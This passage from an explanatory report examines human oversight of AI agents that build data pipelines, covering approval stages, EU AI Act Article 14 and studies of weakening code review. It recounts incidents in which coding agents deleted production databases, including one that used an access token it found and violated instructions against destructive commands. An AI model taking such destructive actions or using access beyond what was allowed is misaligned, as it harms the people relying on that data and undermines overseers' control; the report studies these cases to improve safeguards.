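More importantly, counting interventions doesn't show whether the decisions were right, including those still left to people. Suppose the retailer's nightly run fails after adding the orders of 2 March to the total, and the recovery agent proposes replaying them. The replay is cheap and uses no forbidden data, so it conforms to the policy. If the pipeline isn't idempotent, the replay adds the orders a second time and revenue wrongly becomes 850, even though the system recovered quickly and nobody had to intervene.

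The system's response to changed columns carries a similar risk. It isolated the incompatible data and let the unaffected pipelines continue. If store 12's tills began sending amounts in a new format, the company's revenue table might arrive on time without store 12. The tests measured recovery time, cost, freshness and interventions, none of which would reveal the missing store. To catch this, the policy would need a rule that every open store has a row.

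### Where GovTech and Snowflake put the human decision

In *Breaking the Bottleneck* (2026), Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, says its AIDE framework lets someone who understands the data but can't write production code work directly with an AI assistant.

The user gives the assistant at most ten sample records and a plain-language description. The assistant drafts a data contract, which sets out the structure and rules of the data, and turns it into tests. This often exposes gaps, which the user fills. Once the user settles the contract, the assistant writes the pipeline and adjusts it until it passes the tests. A data engineer reviews the pipeline and the results before approving them. After release, a separate program applies the contract's rules to the real data, and the engineer investigates any violations with the user.

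This would show the retailer's store manager the definition of "repeat customer" before any code existed. But the contract, the tests and the pipeline all depend on the same small sample. If one order in a hundred has no email address, there is a 90% chance that ten random orders will include no such order. GovTech advises teams to start with "real, clean records", which makes awkward cases even less likely to appear. The engineer should therefore add difficult orders to the tests, not just check that the existing tests passed. Using real records may also expose customers' data to the assistant. GovTech calls the early results promising but gives no figures on errors or time saved.

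Snowflake, which sells a data platform, describes five stages. In the first, engineers build pipelines by hand, and in the second, they use AI to complete their code. In the third, agents propose repairs and changes, but a person must explicitly approve them before anything happens. In the fourth, agents carry out selected, well-defined tasks without waiting for approval, while engineers watch and can reverse or take over the work. In the fifth, agents find faults, repair them and verify the result by themselves, while people set the policies and decide which high-impact changes still need their review.

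The difficult decision is which tasks belong at the fourth stage. Snowflake's examples include adapting a pipeline to changes in its source. That could be routine if the till software only renames `store` to `store_id`. But if the software replaces `amount` with `amount_before_tax` and `amount_after_tax`, the agent has to choose which one counts as revenue. The retailer could let agents handle renamed columns automatically and require approval whenever one column becomes two. The stages are a vendor's recommendation to its customers, and Snowflake offers no evidence that teams at the later stages get more reliable data.

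### What happened when agents could delete databases

An approval rule is of little use if the agent's permissions let it act without approval. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit erased a production database, which Dhanorkar and colleagues cite as a large-scale incident. Two cases from 2026 show in more detail how this can happen. Neither agent was building a data pipeline, but a data engineering agent with the same access could do the same damage.

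On 26 February, Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to move a website to Amazon's cloud. He managed the site with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. He had added the site to the Terraform setup that already ran his course platform, DataTalks.Club. The agent had advised him to keep the two separate, but sharing one setup would save perhaps $5–10 a month.

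In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata) explains what went wrong. Terraform keeps a state file that lists the infrastructure it manages. Grigorev had left this file on his old computer, so Terraform treated the infrastructure as missing and began to create it again. He stopped the run and asked the agent to delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive from the old computer and didn't notice the agent unpack it and replace the current state file with the old one, which listed the production database.

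The agent then proposed `terraform destroy`, saying it would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates individually. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and didn't stop it. The command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours later, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake started the problem, but Grigorev could still have prevented the deletion. He let it proceed because the agent's explanation made sense, when he needed to see a list of what the command would delete. He now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself.

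In late April, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database in a different way. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that an agent in the Cursor code editor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, had a problem with its credentials during a routine task in staging, an environment for testing changes before release. The agent tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, which held the production database. It had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked.

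Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine that gave it access to everything in the account. A person who deleted the volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used Railway's API, which deleted the volume immediately.

PocketOS and Railway described the backups differently. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS's founder complained that they were on the same volume as the live data. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps emergency backups elsewhere, and that the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable. PocketOS began rebuilding its data by hand, but Railway later recovered it, as Tom's Hardware also reports. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests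 made through the programming interface.

### Credentials, test environments and rollback

Restricted credentials would probably have prevented both losses. The retailer could give its agent an account that reads invented orders and writes only to a development copy of the warehouse. The production pipeline would run under a separate account whose credentials the agent couldn't reach. Engineers would also have to remove old tokens from the agent's machine, since PocketOS's agent used one it found there. If a particular job requires broader access, a short-lived token for one project limits the damage the agent can do.

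A separate test environment helps only if its credentials are separate too. PocketOS had a test environment, but the agent still reached production from it. The test data should also include late orders, duplicates and missing emails, because without them the agent has little chance of finding its mistakes.

Backups and delayed deletion let the retailer recover when prevention fails. After his loss, Grigorev set up backups outside Terraform's control. A program now restores the latest automatic backup to a new database every night and runs a simple query on it. This is a much better check than a message that the backup succeeded, because he previously had daily backups and assumed he could use them. He also turned on deletion protection, although he notes that a command can still switch it off. An agent with enough permissions could run that command.

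Rolling back a pipeline is more complicated than restoring a deleted database. Suppose a faulty version stores e3 twice on 2 March, and the engineer returns to the old code on 5 March. The order history still contains both copies, so revenue stays at 675. The engineer has to restore the history from before the fault and then replay the orders that have arrived since, which is much easier if the pipeline is idempotent.

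Like a backfill, a restored backup can bring back Ben's erased email, so the engineer must apply the list of erased orders before anyone uses the restored table. Restoring a backup also won't reverse a bonus if the store manager has already paid one based on revenue of 675.

### When Article 14 of the AI Act applies

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems, such as those used for credit scoring. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it.

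An agent that writes the retailer's revenue pipeline isn't normally a high-risk system, so Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve its pull requests. The same is true of a bank's agent that writes an ordinary reporting query. The bank's regulator may require approval under other rules, and the retailer may want it for its own protection.

If the retailer builds a model that decides which customers may pay in instalments, Article 14 applies to that model, and the staff who oversee its decisions need the means to question and override them. Article 14 doesn't automatically apply to the coding agent that prepared the training data. But if an agent worked inside the live credit system, for example by estimating an applicant's missing income before the model scored the applicant, it could be part of the high-risk system. An agent that used each cashier's sales to evaluate staff could also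 fall under the Act, which treats some uses of AI in managing workers as high-risk.

Kang maps Article 14 to the tier with two approvals. Requiring two approvals may be a sensible way to control changes to a credit system's code, but approving the code isn't the same as overseeing the decisions the system later makes about applicants. Dhanorkar and colleagues also overstate what the article covers when they describe human oversight of software development as becoming a strict legal mandate. For credit scoring, the duty begins on 2 December 2027. By then, the retailer would need to have named and trained the people who can overrule the model, even if engineers had approved every line of its pipeline.

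## Why human review of generated code weakens

When an engineer approves a pull request, other people assume somebody has checked the code. A store manager trusts a revenue table partly for that reason, and an auditor may accept the approval as evidence. The assumption is safe only if the reviewer had enough time, understood the code, looked for the right faults, and had learned of any faults that earlier reviews missed. Each condition is harder to meet when agents write most of the code.

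### Whether the reviewer had time

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. Their data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, and the total volume was 3.1 times that of early 2025. The number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as high, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

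| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of unreviewed pull requests grew faster than their share, because the company also produced more pull requests overall. Of every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. A year later, the company produced 310 in the same amount of time, and about 99 had none. On the same scale, the number that reviewers commented on rose from about 39 to about 65, more slowly than the total. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while the number of approvals without comments roughly doubled.

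An approval without comments doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since a short, correct change may not need any. The company also gave its engineers AI tools without spending limits, so its number of code changes probably grew more than it would at most companies. But a small data team can run out of review time with far fewer changes. If the retailer's agents went from 40 changes a week to 80, careful review at 45 minutes each would take 60 hours a week.

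The volume of code may weaken human review more than whether an AI wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) includes an analysis of open-source projects for AI research. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. For accounts that used automation to submit pull requests in bulk, the review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the analysis could detect any use of AI, and it later fell below 30%.

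### Whether the reviewer understood the code

Suppose the agent's revenue query contains the line `WHERE amount > 0`. The line might exclude refunds deliberately, remove test transactions from the tills, or be a common pattern that the agent copied. A colleague who had written it could say which. The agent will also give a reason if asked, but it may not be the real one. To find out, the reviewer has to look for negative amounts in the order events and ask the finance team what those amounts mean, which takes much longer than reading the line.

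Many engineers complain about this loss of intent. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected blog posts and Reddit threads about code review, then used a language model to label the claims in a sample of 3,100. They used these claims to map what practitioners believe causes what. Some practitioners wrote that reviewers have to reconstruct the purpose of code when no person ever had one in mind. Others wrote that clean, conventional code makes reviewers less vigilant. One found reading generated code for a few hours more draining than writing code for twice as long. Another wrote that engineers who review 200 AI pull requests in a single work cycle are "skimming, not reading".

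Agarwal and colleagues also describe how skimming could weaken later reviews, because engineers who skim don't learn how the code works. In the retailer's case, an engineer who never worked out why the query excludes negative amounts can't judge a later change that adds refunds.

These are opinions from a sample that overrepresents enthusiastic early adopters and companies with something to sell. They are a good source of ideas about how review might fail but can't show how often it does.

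Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* Almost half had reviewed more than 40 AI-authored pull requests. Since such pull requests became common, 77.8% had seen an increase in the number they had to review. Of the 195 who gave substantive answers about how their communication with authors had changed, 60.0% described asking for concrete evidence, such as test results or logs, and 37.9% described trying to recover missing intent or context. Rahman and colleagues argue that agents make a change less work to write but not less work to review. If the person who submits it hasn't explained it, tested it and agreed to maintain it, the reviewer has to do that work.

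Respondents to the same survey said they had become stricter in response (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026, *Plausible Is Not Enough*). Of these, 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-authored changes. If doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-authored change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. These answers are self-reported, and a reviewer with 20 changes waiting may behave differently.

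### Whether the reviewer looked for the right faults

A pull request shows the changed code but not the data it runs on. The join that counted Ben's order twice, `JOIN customers USING (customer_email)`, is wrong only because the customer table has two rows for him. The same line would be correct in a warehouse with one row per customer, so a reviewer can't find the fault by reading the code more carefully and has to know to query the data.

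Telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code may not help much. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. The researchers varied the complexity of the code and labelled the revision as written by either a person or an AI. The label had no statistically detectable effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

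AI assistance can also draw reviewers' attention to minor problems. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that reviewers with AI help reported a larger number of minor problems but not a larger number of serious ones. On the retailer's pull request, that might mean five comments about column names and none about duplicate customers. Anyone who later read the comments would probably think the review had been thorough.

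### How approval changes with experience

A reviewer who starts out careful may not stay that way. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this change in public GitHub records of pull requests that five coding agents, including GitHub Copilot and Devin, submitted to fairly popular open-source projects over seven months in 2025. They selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews. They then put each person's reviews in order, split them into tenths, and pooled each tenth across reviewers.

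| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviewer requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

(The first two rows don't add up to 100% because a GitHub reviewer can also comment without approving or requesting changes.)

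Yu and colleagues also compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second half and found that approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and 20% didn't change. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes time spent waiting for a reviewer, so it doesn't necessarily mean that people read for longer.

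Yu and colleagues tested whether reviewers had become more lenient towards everyone by collecting 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects, and 728 of the reviewers had assessed both agents' and people's changes. In January, reviewers approved agents' changes 30.7% of the time and people's changes 37.8% of the time. By June, the rate for people's changes had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' changes was about ten points higher. General leniency would have raised both rates. However, this comparison uses monthly totals, because only 26 reviewers had enough data to follow individually, and the July rate for people's changes, 22.2%, comes from only 207 reviews.

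Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, reanalysed the same data. They again found that approval rose with experience, but described the rate for human-written changes as having no clear trend. Across 10,104 comments, they found no significant decline in vocabulary, technical detail or practical suggestions, and almost no change in length. Together the two papers suggest that experienced reviewers comment less often but write much the same kind of comment.

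### Habit, workload or justified trust

Approvals may have risen because reviewers got into the habit of approving, were too busy to look closely, or learned that the agents' code was usually good. Yu and colleagues favour habit under a growing workload. Their main evidence is that reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those with stable rates wrote slightly more than before. They argue that if trust were justified, reviewers would approve more changes but still inspect them as closely.

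This argument is weaker than it looks, because comments show what reviewers chose to mention rather than how closely they looked. If the agents made fewer mistakes, an equally careful reviewer would approve more changes and comment less. The agents did receive updates during 2025. The typical change stayed about the same size, but changes can become more accurate without becoming smaller.

Yu and colleagues found that approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the date, which suggests that general improvement in the agents was not the cause. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate. Reviewers may also have become better at instructing the agents. A developer who has learned to write clearer requests will get better code and can reasonably approve more of it. Reviewers often do instruct the agents themselves.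 In their own analysis of GitHub activity, Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agents' pull requests had been examined only by the developer who invoked the agent.

Workload would explain the longer waits and fits the figures from He and colleagues. But the correlation between waiting time and approval was weak and could have been due to chance.

The results also depend heavily on Copilot. Approval of its changes rose by 9.1 points, while the rises for Devin and Codex were smaller and statistically uncertain, and approval of Cursor's changes fell slightly. All the projects were open source, and the agents are now more than a year old. Above all, nobody measured code quality, so it's unclear whether reviewers approved more bad changes or just more good ones.

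Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite trend. In mid-2025, over 50% of merged agent pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the rate for human-written pull requests, which held steady at about 14%. They say this conflicts with the habituation study, but the findings could both be true if more changes get a review and each reviewer becomes easier to satisfy. They also warn that some of their results reverse depending on whether the developer who invoked the agent counts as a reviewer. The evidence makes it fairly clear that approval rises with experience, at least in these projects. Reviewers may also look less carefully, which is plausible but has not been shown.

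### When better code lets more faults through

Habit and justified trust can weaken review at the same time, so the distinction between them may matter less than it seems. In a hypothetical example, a team doubles its output, its agent becomes twice as reliable, and its reviewers catch half the share of faults they did before.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 100 | 200 |
| Faulty changes | 10 (10%) | 10 (5%) |
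| Faults that reviewers catch | 6 (60%) | 3 (30%) |
| Faults that get through | 4 | 7 |
| Changes approved | 94% | 98.5% |

The reviewers are right to trust the agent more, but the number of faults that reach production still rises from four to seven. If they had continued to catch 60% of the faults, four would have reached production, as before, and they would have approved 97% of the changes. Most of the increase in the approval rate therefore comes from better code and the rest from weaker review, but nobody could separate the two by looking at approval rates alone.

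The best evidence that weaker review did little harm comes from He and colleagues. The share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, an earlier change fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if lighter review had let many more bad changes through. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature. Reviewers also continued to examine AI-authored code, writing about 9% more comments on it than on other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month.

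This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But the revert rate can fall while the number of reverts rises. In the hypothetical example, if engineers reverted every fault that got through, the number of reverts would rise from four to seven, while the revert rate would fall from 4% to 3.5% of the changes submitted. Similarly, at the company, reverts per developer rose 1.4 times while pull requests per developer rose 1.8 times.

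He and colleagues also point out that many defects, incidents and maintenance problems don't lead to reverts. Engineers can revert a change only after somebody notices that it is wrong. If the retailer's table reports 500 for a store that took 425, the faulty query may stay in place for months without affecting the revert rate.

### Reviewers who never hear about their mistakes

Silent errors also prevent reviewers from learning. The studies of review above didn't focus on data teams, so the rest of this argument is an inference.

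A reviewer who misses a fault in a website may find out when a page stops loading and customers complain, and may then check the next change more carefully. But a reviewer who approves a pipeline that sometimes counts an order twice will probably hear nothing. Kothari's experiment showed that pipelines with such faults are common, even among those that pass a snapshot test.

Suppose a reviewer approves 100 pipelines, ten of them are faulty, and only one of the ten faults comes to light within a year. The agent appears to have been right 99 times out of 100, so the reviewer could reasonably trust it more and spend less time on each change. But the real fault rate is ten times what the reviewer believes, so the added trust is unwarranted. A conscientious reviewer who pays attention to past results may be misled as easily as a lazy or tired one.

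The same experience may also teach reviewers to look for the wrong things, because they hear about crashes in code they approved but mostly don't hear about silent errors. After a year, the retailer's engineer might remember three missing columns and a timeout, and check every new pipeline for those but not for duplicates, because nobody had ever reported one.

Yu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed, alongside data on later defects. For a data pipeline, this would work only if somebody looked for the defects. Otherwise the reviewer would see a high approval rate and almost no recorded defects, which would seem like a reason to relax. The retailer could instead pick a few approved pipelines each month, recalculate their tables with an independent query, and send the results to whoever approved them.

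### Rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals

Yu and colleagues also propose rotating reviewers, so that nobody handles too many of the agent's changes, and having a second person inspect the work of anyone who approves many changes in a row. They didn't test either idea.

Rotating reviewers might bring in people who aren't yet used to approving changes, but a new reviewer who rejects more changes isn't necessarily catching more faults. Someone from another team may object to the formatting and not know that the finance team subtracts each refund from revenue for the day of the original sale. Rotation also doesn't reduce the total workload. The retailer might do better to keep the same person responsible for the revenue table and occasionally ask someone new to review a change independently.

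A long run of approvals is a poor warning sign by itself, because good code also produces long runs. In the hypothetical example, a reviewer who catches 60% of faults after the agent improves will approve 97% of changes. If faults arrive at random, this reviewer has a 54% chance of approving any given set of 20 consecutive changes. For a reviewer who catches only 30% of faults, the chance is 74%. An alert after 20 straight approvals would therefore go off often for both. The second inspection might still find faults, but inspecting a random sample of approved changes would serve the same purpose and also cover reviewers who reject just enough to avoid the alert.

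### Planting faults

Deliberately planting faults is a more direct way to test whether reviewers catch them. Researchers already do this in experiments, including the one by Singh and colleagues. Using it as a routine check on a data team's review of agents' work is only a proposal here.

To test reviewers, the retailer could occasionally submit a revenue query that uses `SUM(DISTINCT amount)` or omits the safeguard against duplicates. Reviewers should know that these tests happen but not when, and the system must block the faulty change from merging even if someone approves it. Unlike the other checks on reviewers, these tests give them prompt feedback about an error that would otherwise go unnoticed.

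A small number of planted faults isn't enough to rank individual reviewers reliably. If someone catches 12 out of 20, the best estimate of their catch rate is 60%, but a 95% interval runs from about 36% to 81%. The retailer would learn more by combining the whole team's results and comparing kinds of fault. If the team caught nearly every missing column but few duplicates, it would know it needed an automated test for duplicates. The results would still cover only the faults somebody thought to plant, and a team short of time would have to spend some of it reviewing fake changes.

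### Making changes smaller and easier to review

Some teams already ask for smaller changes. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 200 people described how they had adapted their review practices, and 45.0% mentioned controls such as smaller pull requests, standard templates, or refusing to start a review until the change met basic conditions. One respondent asked for broad generated changes to be submitted in several stages, because the effort of reviewing them grew so quickly. The survey doesn't show whether these controls help reviewers catch more faults, but the experiment with complex code gives some reason to think simpler changes would help.

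At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request instead grew from 35 to 61 lines, while each reviewer also had more pull requests to read.

Reviewing related pipeline changes separately can hide a fault. Suppose a retailer's first pull request lets customers register separately online and in the shop, and the next joins orders to customers by email address. Each looks correct on its own, but if a customer registers in both places with the same email address, the join counts each of their orders twice. The retailer should keep the join and the table it depends on in the same review, even if that makes the change larger.

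Another approach is to make whoever submits the change supply more of the evidence. One respondent in the survey wanted generated SQL to come with the database's plan for running the query, the size of the sample table and a note on how to undo the change. The reviewer might then see from the plan that the change would rebuild the whole revenue table. The retailer could add the six delivery tests and a sentence from the store manager defining "repeat customer". Preparing this material takes work, but it is usually easier for the person who made the request than for a reviewer who has to guess what the request meant.

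### Whether AI reviewers make the same mistakes

AI review is the most widely used of these remedies. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests written by AI agents and found that 248,641 (8.8%) had received at least one AI review. In 208,145 cases, the same product had written and reviewed the change. The study didn't test whether the reviews found real faults. It also notes that two products may run on the same underlying model, so using a different product for review doesn't guarantee an independent opinion.

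Practitioners disagree about how well AI review works. One source in the collection by Agarwal and colleagues claims that CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, catches about 82% of planted bugs with a 15% false positive rate. Another says that automated review finds style problems but misses faults that appear only when a system is busy, though neither claim is about data pipelines.

There is some evidence from scientific peer review that AI reviewers tend to notice the same things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. AI reviewers repeated one another's criticisms 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers, so a second AI reviewer may add less than a second person would. But AI and human reviewers overlapped only 5.1% of the time, and 81.8% of the points that only an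 AI had raised were correct, so adding an AI to a human review could be very useful. The study doesn't show whether these results apply to code, or whether an AI reviewer overlooks the mistakes of an AI author.

A model that reviews pipeline code may miss some of the mistakes made by the model that wrote it and catch others. The models in Kothari's tests shared a weakness with repeated data, so a reviewing model might easily overlook the same duplicate as the model that wrote the query. But the strongest models did much better after a short warning, so a model that forgets about duplicates when writing code may still find them when told what to look for.

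The retailer could settle this for its own tools by giving the AI reviewer several pipelines with known faults and several without. It should also let the reviewer run the code. An AI that only reads the query has to work out that two copies of e3 could arrive in the same batch. If the reviewer's instructions require it to test that case and compare revenue with the reference result, it will get 675 instead of 425, even if it would have written the same faulty query itself.
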